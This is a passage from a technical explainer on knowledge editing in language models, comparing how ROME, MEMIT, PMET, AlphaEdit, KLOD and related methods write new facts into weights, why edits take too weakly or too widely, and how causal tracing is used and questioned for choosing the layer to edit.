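To test this, the researchers collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch, and applied five editing methods. They measured how much the model's output scores and the probability of the original answer changed for the watched fact. CLaRE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with these changes, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. GradSim, an earlier technique that compares the gradients of two facts, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast and needed about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3 8B, compared with GradSim's 32 gigabytes.

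These correlations may be somewhat inflated. The researchers chose pairs to cover the whole range from slight to severe disturbance, which usually gives a higher correlation than choosing pairs at random. For Llama 3 8B, the main analysis gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, but a second analysis of the same pairs in the same study gave only 0.62 to 0.71. Both measures also record changes in the model's output that may not change its answer.

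Even so, CLaRE can help testers find prompts they would be unlikely to think of. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of 1,149 closely linked facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. For the iPhone edit, a tester could rank a few thousand stored facts by their similarity to the edit and turn the top twenty into neighbourhood prompts, alongside prompts about the iPod and the iPad.

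### Text before the question

People rarely ask a chatbot a question with no text before it. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CHED, to test how earlier text affects an edit. They took CounterFact's edits, found words that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and had GPT-4o mini write a short sentence using each word. For example, one sentence for an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer is about FIBA, basketball's governing body.

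An edit counted as successful only if the model's output contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one. These success rates were measured after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Park and colleagues propose the CoRE method as a remedy.

| Text before the edit prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Sentence with the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Sentence with a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
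| Sentence with the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |

The last row probably overstates the damage, because a model that has just read about basketball may mention it again even after giving the new answer. The row above it is more worrying. In a separate test that put the sentence in the user's turn of a chat, MEMIT succeeded 74% of the time when the sentence was linked to the old answer and 87% when it was random. So the museum sentence in the iPhone set is an easy test, and a remark about charging an Apple Watch would be a harder one.

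CoRE modifies MEMIT's search for a new hidden state. MEMIT already tries the edit prompt after several neutral openings, such as text beginning with "Therefore". CoRE instead uses openings made from the subject and the old and new answers. It also adds a penalty proportional to Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², summed over every pair of openings, to keep the hidden states similar whatever text comes before the prompt. This helps, but the edit still fails nearly half the time when a sentence containing the old answer comes before the prompt.

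Instructions placed before a question can also lower an edit's score. When Yang and colleagues added them to prompts for Llama 3 8B, ROME's score on the edited questions fell from 0.99 to 0.93, while GRACE's fell from 1.00 to 0.41. The added text may well have kept GRACE from finding the matching entry in its codebook.

Users may also dispute a model's answer. HalluEditBench includes up to ten rounds in which the tester challenges the answer, and *SAKE* (2025) uses prompts that cast doubt on the new answer or suggest the old one. In both, such challenges easily changed the model's answer when the new fact had been supplied in the prompt.

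Some edits teach a model a whole passage. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models edited this way had trouble recalling facts from late in the passage, and that putting the earlier part of the passage before the question almost restored their recall. Tests of such edits therefore need questions about single facts, without any of the passage in the prompt.

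### Leaving the prompts to a language model

The specialists in the KEditVis interviews wanted software that writes test prompts from a user's description of the edit. A language model can write text in bulk, as GPT-4o mini did for CHED, producing more than 314,000 sentences, too many for a research group to write by hand. It saves less work on a single edit, because someone still has to read the prompts.

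Test questions can lose a link in the chain, as in MQuAKE's 672 incomplete cases. They can also contain text that no user would write. CHED's sentences scored 3.4 out of 5 for coherence when graded by GPT-4o mini, the model that had written them. Rewording an edit prompt can also change the relation. If the prompt becomes "Which company assembles the iPhone?", Foxconn is a correct answer both before and after the edit. The expected answers need checking as well, since a model that fills in the name of Microsoft's chief executive from memory may give the kind of outdated answer that editing is meant to correct.

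Running the prompts on the unedited model is a quick way to find some of these mistakes. If the model completes the edit prompt with "Apple" but answers a supposed rewording with "Foxconn", the rewording has probably changed the question. This check works less well when the edit corrects a fact the model actually gets wrong, because the model may have no settled answer and may respond differently to each wording.

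## How the new fact is written into the weights, and why it takes too weakly or too widely

Once the record and test prompts are ready, ROME and MEMIT first search for a vector that would make the model give the target, then change MLP weights to produce that vector. An edit takes too weakly when the new weights don't fully produce the vector. It takes too widely when the new weights also change the outputs for other keys, or when the vector makes the model give the target in answers where it doesn't belong.

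### Searching for the new value

Take the edit prompt "The iPhone is made by" with the target "Microsoft". ROME's search concerns the output of one MLP layer at the token "iPhone". The program replaces that output with a trial vector *z*, runs the rest of the model and reads off the probability of "Microsoft". Gradient descent then adjusts *z*, with all weights fixed, to lower a loss that Meng and colleagues define as

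L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o∗ | xⱼ + p, with z) + KL( P(· | p′, with z) ‖ P(· | p′) ).

Here *o*∗ is the target, *p* is the edit prompt and *x*ⱼ is one of *N* random prefixes. The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The model generates the prefixes, which are 50 snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, to help the edit work when different text comes before the prompt.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they agree. The prompt *p*′ is "iPhone is a", so the second term penalises any *z* that changes how the model describes the iPhone in general. Without this term, a vector that made the model describe the iPhone as software could score as well as one that changed only its maker. Meng and colleagues call the result of the search *v*∗.

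MEMIT searches in much the same way for an addition δ to the full hidden state after the last of its chosen layers. But this hidden state also includes contributions from attention and the lower layers, and Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PMET* that MLP weights shouldn't have to reproduce them. PMET searches for separate additions to the attention output and the MLP output, and writes only the MLP part into the weights.

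To justify leaving the attention weights unchanged, Li and colleagues tracked 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J. After layer 15, the MLP layers changed the hidden state less and less, while attention kept changing it. They concluded that attention mostly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge and few facts. This evidence is indirect, and their method's gain over the best earlier one was modest, at 3.3% on CounterFact and 0.4% on ZsRE, averaged over efficacy and generalization.

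### Writing the value into one layer

ROME also needs the subject's key, *k*∗. This is the vector that enters the matrix *W* at the subject's last token, averaged over random prefixes. ROME then adds to *W* the update

Δ = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

*Wk*∗ is what the layer returned for the iPhone before the edit, so *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the change the edit has to make. The matrix *C* equals *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the keys of other pieces of text, so it records the directions in which keys commonly point. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* once from a sample of Wikipedia and reuse it for every edit. *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of the same shape as *W*, and the denominator is a single number.

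When Δ multiplies *k*∗, the row and the denominator cancel and leave exactly *v*∗ − *Wk*∗. The edited layer therefore returns *v*∗ for the iPhone. For any other key *k*, it returns the old value plus a share of the same change:

share(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

A neighbour with a large share moves towards Microsoft along with the iPhone. ROME gives *k*∗ its new value while minimising the sum of squared changes to the values of the sampled keys. It has no term for any particular neighbour.

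### A worked example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the iPhone's key is *k*∗ = (1, 0) and the iPod's is *k*′ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8.

| | C = I | C = I + 9k′k′ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the iPhone's key | 100% | 100% |
| Change at the iPod's key | 80% | 19% |
| Change at a third key, (0, 1) | 0% | −102% |
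| Relative size of the update | 1 | 1.43 |

In the left-hand column, *C* is the identity matrix *I*, so no direction is more common than another. *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is then (1, 0), and the iPod's share is 0.8. The layer's output for the iPod changes by four fifths of what the edit intended for the iPhone, which could well be enough to make the model attribute the iPod to Microsoft too.

In the right-hand column, the text sample also contains nine copies of the iPod's key. This makes *C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (0.424, −0.432), and the iPod's share falls to (0.424 × 0.8 − 0.432 × 0.6) / 0.424, or about 0.19. But the update has to be 1.43 times as large to make the full change for the iPhone while nearly cancelling at the iPod's key, which points in a similar direction.

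With *C* = *I*, the edit did not affect the third key. Now that key receives a change as large as the iPhone's, in the opposite direction. The formula protects the key that occurs nine times by allowing a larger change to the key that occurs once. In a real model, the same arithmetic should give the least protection to subjects that the Wikipedia sample rarely mentions.

Meng and colleagues illustrate under-editing and over-editing in generated text with the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL placed Curie in medicine or physics depending on the prompt's wording. After an edit with MEND, it also called another physicist, Robert Millikan, a medical scientist. ROME changed Curie's field across wordings and left Millikan's unchanged. Fifteen volunteers then compared texts for 50 edits. They rated ROME's text as more consistent with the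 new fact 1.8 times as often as the text from constrained fine-tuning, but found it somewhat less fluent.

### Many facts and several layers

ROME's formula gives one key its exact new value. To write many facts at once, MEMIT instead looks for a compromise. Meng and colleagues minimise the sum of two errors:

Σ (old keys) ‖(W + Δ)k − Wk‖² + Σ (edited facts) ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖²,

where *m* is the value wanted for each edited fact. The solution is

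Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of *M*₁ are the values wanted for them. *R* = *M*₁ − *WK*₁ is the difference between those values and the ones the old weights produce. *C*₀, which has the same role as *C* in ROME, is λ times the average of *kk*ᵀ over a sample of text. A larger λ protects old knowledge more strongly but weakens the edit. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes many locate-then-edit methods as variants of this trade-off.

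Because MEMIT balances the two errors against each other, it no longer delivers the whole change. In the worked example, with the iPhone as the only edited fact, MEMIT's formula gives the iPhone 50% of the change and the iPod 40% when *C*₀ = *I*. When *C*₀ = *I* + 9*k*′*k*′ᵀ, they receive 30% and 6%. Protecting the iPod therefore weakens MEMIT's edit, whereas in ROME it requires a larger update.

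Spreading the edit over several layers makes up part of the shortfall. If the chosen layers are 4 to 8, MEMIT assigns a fifth of the missing change to layer 4, a quarter of what is then missing to layer 5, and so on until layer 8 is assigned all that remains. It recomputes the hidden states after each layer because each change alters the input to the layers above. Layer 5 can therefore compensate for what layer 4 fails to write, but any shortfall at layer 8 remains because it is the last layer edited. If every layer wrote half of its assigned part, and each change carried through to layer 8 at full strength, about a quarter of the total would still be missing at the end.

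*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this balancing of old against new with a projection. Before adding an update to *W*, it removes every part of the update that would act on the main directions of the keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the layer's output for those keys stays almost the same. In the worked example, the projection would cut the iPod's share to zero, but the update would have to be 1.67 times as large to still give the iPhone its full change, or about 7 times as large if the cosine between the two keys were 0.99.

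### Why an edit takes too weakly

Under-editing can begin in either step. The search may end with a hidden state that doesn't make the target probable, or the new weights may not produce the state that the search found. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) separated the two by computing the target's perplexity once with the state from the search inserted directly and once with the state that the edited weights produced.

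When MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL, the target's average perplexity was 1.04 with the state the search had found, but 11,361 with the state the edited weights produced. The search had worked, and the failure came from writing its result into the weights. The average is of 1/*p* over all edits, where *p* is the target's probability, so a minority of badly failed edits accounts for most of the 11,361. MEMIT still got 79% of the edits right. For PMET on the same model, the perplexity was already 12,599 with the state the search had found, so the search had also failed for some facts.

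To fix this, they repeat both steps on the edited model until the two perplexities differ by no more than 1. They tested this method on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with EasyEdit's default settings. In each run they made 1,000 CounterFact edits, and they repeated it three times with different facts. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's most probable next token.

| Model and method | Passes | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
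|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 → 4 | 79.00% → 99.67% | 22.00% → 35.67% | 75.00% → 68.67% |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 → 10 | 21.67% → 99.33% | 3.00% → 24.67% | 91.67% → 75.33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 → 2 | 99.00% → 99.33% | 75.00% → 80.67% | 69.33% → 66.33% |
| GPT-J, PMET | 1 → 3 | 98.00% → 99.00% | 76.00% → 76.67% | 68.33% → 68.33% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 1 → 2 | 91.67% → 14.33% | 70.33% → 9.67% | 29.33% → 6.67% |
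| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 1 → 2 | 94.33% → 95.33% | 68.33% → 70.00% | 76.33% → 75.33% |

ROME is not in the table because it has to write the 1,000 facts one after another, which ruined all three models in the first round.

Repeating the edit made PMET work on GPT-2 XL, but locality fell from 91.67% to 75.33%. The starting value was high partly because an edit that doesn't take can hardly affect other facts. Generalization also stayed low. After ten passes, the model gave the target on nearly every edit prompt but on only a quarter of the rewordings. Every pass optimises the same prompt, so further passes can't be expected to make the edit work for other wordings.

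A second pass of MEMIT made Llama 2 unusable. Perplexity on ordinary text was 31 before editing, 42 after the first pass and about 9,400 after the second. The first pass had already reduced locality to 29%, while PMET kept it at 76% on the same model. Baghel and colleagues suspect that the collapse came from MEMIT's less precise updates combined with something in how Meta trained Llama 2, but they didn't test this.

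Extra passes can reduce locality even without a collapse. On ZsRE, three passes of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL raised efficacy from 69% to 100% but lowered locality from 32% to 23%, and the combined score fell slightly. Anyone who repeats an edit should therefore rerun the neighbourhood prompts after every pass and keep a copy of the earlier weights. All these runs edited 1,000 facts at once, so the shortfall may well be smaller when only one fact is edited.

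### Including a neighbour in the search

More passes can make over-editing worse, because each one pushes the target again and none of them defends the neighbours. Baghel and colleagues therefore added a neighbour to MEMIT's search for δ:

loss(δ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(new answer | prefixᵢ + edit prompt, with δ) + KL term − log P(old answer | neighbour's prompt, with δ).

In their example, the edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad, and the added term rewards the answer "Apple" for the iPhone 11. The search applies the same δ to the edit prompt and the neighbour's prompt, so it favours a δ that changes the iPad's producer but not the iPhone 11's. In the worked example, the iPod would still receive 80% of δ, but this would do less harm.

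On 739 facts with GPT-2 XL and four passes of MEMIT, this raised locality from 52% to 86%. Efficacy stayed at 99%, and generalization fell from 38% to 36%. On 960 facts with GPT-J, locality rose from 63% to 81% and generalization fell from 79% to 75%. With PMET, locality rose by 18 points on GPT-2 XL and 15 on GPT-J.

Llama 2 was again the exception. With the added neighbour, PMET's efficacy ended at 62% instead of 96%, its locality at 26% instead of 70%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose to about 1,400. Baghel and colleagues could not explain this either.

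The test also covered only favourable facts. Each needed at least two neighbours for which the model already gave the dataset's answer, one for the search and another for the test. ZsRE has only one unrelated question per record, which ruled it out. Similarly, someone who edits the iPhone's maker and uses the iPod in the search needs the iPad or another product to test whether the protection extends beyond the iPod.

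### When the target answers other questions about the subject

Protecting neighbours does not protect other facts about the same subject. As with the year in the Reza Aslan question, the hidden state at "iPhone", and therefore the key, is the same whether the prompt continues with "is made by" or "first went on sale in". The edited layer returns the new value in both cases, and neither *C* nor AlphaEdit's projection can prevent it. Whether the new maker affects the answer then depends on how the later layers use the rest of the sentence. ROME's search could also disturb other facts about the iPhone, and its loss guards against this only by checking how the model continues "iPhone is a".

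Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences with a benchmark called EVOKE in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. In one example, they edit the model to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then ask questions that mention Microsoft or a founder but can't be answered with "Steve Jobs". The table gives the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the edit's target answer, with a sample question of each kind. LTI is the method they propose to reduce the overfitting.

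| Sample question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 11.12% |
| "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 10.18% |
| "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 0.73% |

Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit. ROME and MEMIT attach the target to the subject, as expected from the argument about keys, and leave other subjects mostly alone. Plain fine-tuning also attaches it to the relation, and gave the target a probability of 56% on questions like the one about Amazon. Testing ROME only on neighbourhood prompts would therefore make it look far better than it is.

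Editing with ROME helped somewhat with reasoning, raising the probability of the correct answer to the multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, from 5% to 18%. But in about two thirds of the cases, the edit's target was more probable than the correct answer. Some failures on these questions thus occur because the model outputs the target instead of a correct answer it could otherwise have given.

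Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a single case that fits this account. Using *KnowledgeDebugger*, a graphical tool for inspecting edits, they examined which words each layer of GPT-2 XL favoured after "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After ROME had changed the answer to Germany at layer 17, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. The edited model reached its answer 15 layers before the point where the original model first hinted at its own, which suggests that the edit forces the model to output the word without changing the knowledge from which it would normally derive the answer.

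Zhang and colleagues then tried the usual cures for overfitting:

- **Limiting how far weights may move.** A tight limit reduced the overfitting but also stopped the edit from reaching rewordings, and a loose limit brought the overfitting back.
- **Writing many facts together.** Batches of up to 1,000 facts made little difference, since each fact still had only its own prompt.
- **Adding rewordings of the edit prompt.** This helped on rewordings and made everything else worse, probably because it taught the model to give the target whatever the wording.
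- **Adding other facts about the subject.** Including, for instance, that Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond improved the results on all the overfitting tests.

Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), builds on the observation that an unedited model usually handles a new fact sensibly when the prompt contains it. While searching for the new value, LTI compares the model being edited with the unedited model that has the fact in its prompt. One penalty keeps the two models' hidden states at the subject similar in a later layer, and another keeps their next-word probabilities similar. LTI also retains the usual term that rewards the target.

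Adding LTI to ROME reduced the target's probability, as the table shows, but otherwise did little harm. Success on rewordings fell from 99% to 96%, and the probability of the correct multi-hop answer stayed at about 17%. On other questions about the subject, the correct answer was more probable than the target in 28% of cases, up from 7% with ROME alone but still far below the unedited model's 80%.

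### Stopping once the target is likely enough

All the losses so far include the term −log *P*, which keeps falling until the target's probability reaches 1. A training step can reduce this term by raising the target's score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. In *KLOD* (2026), Jeong, Kim and Kang argue that lowering the other scores causes much of the damage in fine-tuning. For example, lowering the score of "Apple" after "The iPhone is made by" changes weights that the model also uses for the iPod.

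Their loss has three parts:

loss = max(0, logit(α) − logit(p)) + 0.6 · KL(other answers) + 1.2 · KL(prompt).

The first part uses logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the target's probability. This part becomes zero once *p* reaches the threshold α, set at 0.85, so training then stops raising the target's probability. The second part leaves out the target and preserves the proportions among all other words. If the target is Microsoft and the unedited model gave Apple eight times the probability of Samsung, the edited model should keep that ratio within the remaining 15%. The third part keeps the model's predictions within the prompt unchanged.

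Jeong and colleagues wrote 3,000 CounterFact edits into one MLP matrix of Llama 3 8B. They compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, the improved fine-tuning method of Yang, Tang and colleagues. The two methods differ only in their loss function.

| Loss | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LocFT-BF) | 99.77% | 55.83% | 1.87% |
| KLOD, α = 0.85 | 99.70% | 47.37% | 44.75% |
| KLOD without the term for other answers | 99.70% | 52.70% | 9.15% |
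| KLOD without the prompt term | 99.60% | 52.05% | 41.30% |
| Threshold only | 99.72% | 61.73% | 2.02% |

The threshold alone barely improved locality. Nearly all the gain came from preserving the other answers, which supports the diagnosis that pushing down the alternatives causes the harm. The threshold is still useful for adjusting the balance between generalization and locality. Raising α to 1 increased generalization to 62% and reduced locality to 19%, while edits often failed with α below 0.4. On Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD scored higher than ordinary training on both generalization (68% against 55%) and locality (29% against 8%).

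Even so, more than half of the predictions on unrelated prompts changed in both models. KLOD limits the damage from 3,000 edits but does not come close to preventing it. It is fast, taking 0.37 seconds per edit compared with 0.16 for ordinary training.

Jeong and colleagues tested the loss only in fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT use the same unlimited −log *P* in their searches, and in Baghel's MEMIT runs the wanted states typically gave the target a probability well over 90%. Stopping the search at 85% and preserving the other answers might therefore reduce overfitting in ROME and MEMIT too, but none of these studies tried it.

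### Collapse after a single edit

An over-edited model can usually still write, but a single edit with ROME's original code can destroy that ability. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that edits from CounterFact caused such collapses in all three models it examined, mostly when the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues checked this pattern in GPT-2 XL with three edits that earlier studies had not used.

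| Edit prompt | Target | Place of the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China is located on the continent of" | Antarctica | One token, first in the prompt | Perplexity rose fiftyfold |
| "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" | Australia | Several tokens, first in the prompt | No harm |
| "The capital of Germany is" | Paris | One token, later in the prompt | No harm |

For "China", the size of the update and the denominator in ROME's formula both lay about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range.

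*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced the collapse to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its code. The formula uses the subject's key averaged over random prefixes throughout. The code also uses the subject's key without a prefix, so the denominator multiplies *C*⁻¹ times the averaged key by the unprefixed key. The two keys are usually similar, so the mismatch usually does no harm.

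The two keys differ at the first position of a prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens from which attention could bring in information, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key lies far from those of later tokens. The product in the denominator then comes close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, it averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for ordinary ones, so the division made the update hundreds of times too large. The worst edit raised perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. Editing "Sri Lanka" avoids this problem because its last token, where the edit is made, is not the first token of the prompt.

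*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found the same mismatch independently. Its corrected code uses one kind of key throughout, which made the updates orders of magnitude smaller.

This kind of correction prevents the collapse but reveals under-editing. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key everywhere, perplexity in GPT-2 XL stayed near 70 on the dangerous edits, but the model gave the target answer for only 5% of them. The test prompts began with the subject, so they produced the unusual key instead of the averaged key used in the edit. Adding a random snippet of text before the prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization reached only 17%, and users can't be relied on to add such a snippet themselves.

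More recent models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid most of the problem by accident, because they put a special start token before any text and so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. An editing script that omits it would bring the problem back. CounterFact also contains a separate set of 21 records that are dangerous for Llama 2, all with subjects that end in a full stop. The same records do no harm in Llama 3, and Yang and colleagues did not explain the cause.

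## Finding the layer to edit by causal tracing

ROME's formula can be applied to any MLP layer, so users must first choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose theirs by causal tracing, a test that shows which hidden states restore an answer after noise has wiped it out. Many later studies chose layers the same way.

### Three kinds of run

Tracing needs a prompt that the model already completes correctly, such as "The iPhone is made by". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and a program saves every hidden state and the probability of "Apple". In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise hides which product the prompt is about, so the probability of "Apple" falls.

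The third run repeats the corrupted one, noise included, but at one token and one layer the program overwrites the hidden state with the copy from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture. If "Apple" becomes likely again, the restored state contained information that the noise had destroyed. The program repeats this run for every token and every layer, and gives each hidden state a score called its indirect effect:

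indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) defines the total effect as P(clean) − P(corrupted), the full drop in probability that the noise causes. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of that drop recovered by restoring one state, which makes models easier to compare.

In an invented example, the model gives "Apple" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.75.

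| Restored hidden state | P("Apple") | Indirect effect | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iPhone", layer 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 60% |
| "iPhone", layer 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 7% |
| "made", layer 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1% |
| "by", layer 25 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 87% |

The noise can have an even larger effect in a real model. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), it lowered the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001.

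Researchers average the indirect effects over many prompts, and the averages tend to show two peaks, as in the invented table. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both peaks in all four models they mainly studied. The late peak, at the end of the prompt, is expected because the model predicts the next word from that position. Editors use the early peak, which lies at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers and comes mainly from the MLP layers.

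### From a trace to a preset

A single MLP layer adds too little for restoring it alone to have much effect, so researchers usually restore the outputs of about ten neighbouring MLP layers together, which makes the scores less specific to individual layers. Hase and colleagues explain that, with a window of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage wherever the fact is stored. When they used narrower windows, many of the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

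The MEMIT paper also separated the effect of the MLP layers from that of attention by restoring a clean hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If restoring the state then has a much smaller effect, that effect must depend largely on the MLP layers. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) followed this convention with Gemma 2 2B and chose layers 3 to 10, where the results of disabling the MLP layers and disabling attention differed most.

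The chosen range, such as MEMIT's layers 13 to 17 for GPT-2 XL, then becomes the preset for later users. Llama 3 came out after MEMIT, so its preset of layers 4 to 8 can't come from the original traces.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, ran their own causal tracing on newer models, using 100 CounterFact prompts for each. They chose the six neighbouring layers with the highest total indirect effect for each base model and for the developer's instruction-tuned version.

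| Model | Peak layer, base → tuned | Layers chosen, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 → 12 | 8–13 → 9–14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 → 4 | 2–7 → 3–8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 → 14 | 6–11 → 12–17 |

The two ranges for Qwen3 have no layer in common, so a preset for the base model might not suit the version that people chat with. But this evidence is thin. Only 41 to 62 of the 100 prompts were usable for each model, because a prompt counted only if the noise lowered the answer's probability by more than 0.01. At layer 14 of the tuned Qwen3, restoring one state closed 111% of the gap on average, which means the answer often became more probable than in the clean run. Such ratios are unreliable when the gap is small, so Park and Jo left facts with a clean probability below 0.1 out of one of their comparisons.

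*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) had earlier tried to reproduce the averages of Meng and colleagues, and also found the pattern less stable than they had reported.

Tracing is slow because it needs many runs. A ten-token prompt in a model with 28 layers requires 280 restored runs. Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one graphics card to trace 652 facts in GPT-J, or just over a minute per fact. Testing one editing method on the same facts at eight layers took about eight hours. At that rate, testing 100 facts at all 28 layers would take a little over four hours and would show directly where edits work.

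### Testing the step from recall to editing

Editing the weights at the traced layer seems natural. If restoring the states around layer 5 makes the model output "Apple" again, the model probably recalls the iPhone's maker there, and the weights that produce those states probably store the fact.

Hase and colleagues were the first to test the last step fact by fact. Many of the facts they traced in GPT-J peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If the argument were right, ROME should do worse on those facts when it edits layer 6, its default in this model.

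The study used only CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, about a third of those tried, and edited each fact separately at each of nine layers between the first and the last. The efficacy score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the possible increase in the target's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and efficacy. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

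They then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain. The table gives the share explained by the choice of layer alone and by the layer and the trace together.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7% → 94.8% | 27.9% → 30.3% | 1.1% → 1.5% |
| MEMIT | 67.7% → 67.8% | 24.6% → 26.9% | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 75.6% → 75.8% | 6.1% → 6.3% | 0.5% → 0.8% |

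The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's efficacy. The trace alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total by only 0.1 percentage points. However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must lie between that layer and the others. The 94.7% therefore mainly shows that the last layer is a bad place to edit, and it left little for the trace to explain. Generalization is a fairer test because the layer explains much less of its variation, and there the trace still added only 2.4 points.

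Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread so thinly that any layer holds part of them. For these 74 facts, the trace added 0.2 points. The results were also similar with GPT-2 XL, with ZsRE, with a wider tracing window, and with a test that sets hidden states to zero instead of restoring them.

They also tested kinds of editing that might depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing a fact. For erasure, the tracing results improved the prediction of editing success by at most 0.3 points. The largest improvement, 3.2 points, came from an artificial task in which fine-tuning taught the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject. That task copies the conditions of tracing and has little practical use.

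Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Editing a different layer can then override what the original layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running hidden state. This fits how ROME searches for a new value, which doesn't require the edited layer to have stored "Apple" before.

These experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. Later researchers have mostly accepted the objection, including some who still use tracing. Friedman and Song, for example, list it among the limitations of their method.

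### Different wordings, different layers

A trace can also give different answers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced several wordings in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

| Prompt | Layer indicated |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
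| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

All five results lie in the same broad region, but they don't identify a single layer to edit. An editor who traced only the second prompt would choose a layer on one side of MEMIT's preset range of 13 to 17, and one who traced only the third would choose a layer on the other side. These are single cases, and Benz and colleagues present them as observations that need a larger study.

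They edited Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 17, EasyEdit's default, although a trace pointed to layer 7. Editing at layer 7 gave similar results, so the unusually early appearance of "Germany" doesn't seem to come from ignoring the trace.

The layer where an answer first appears also doesn't reliably show where the model recalls it. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring words by layer 3, far earlier than the traces indicated. When Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early, so the model had probably just matched "downtown" with "Seattle".

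### Where traces and edits agree on average

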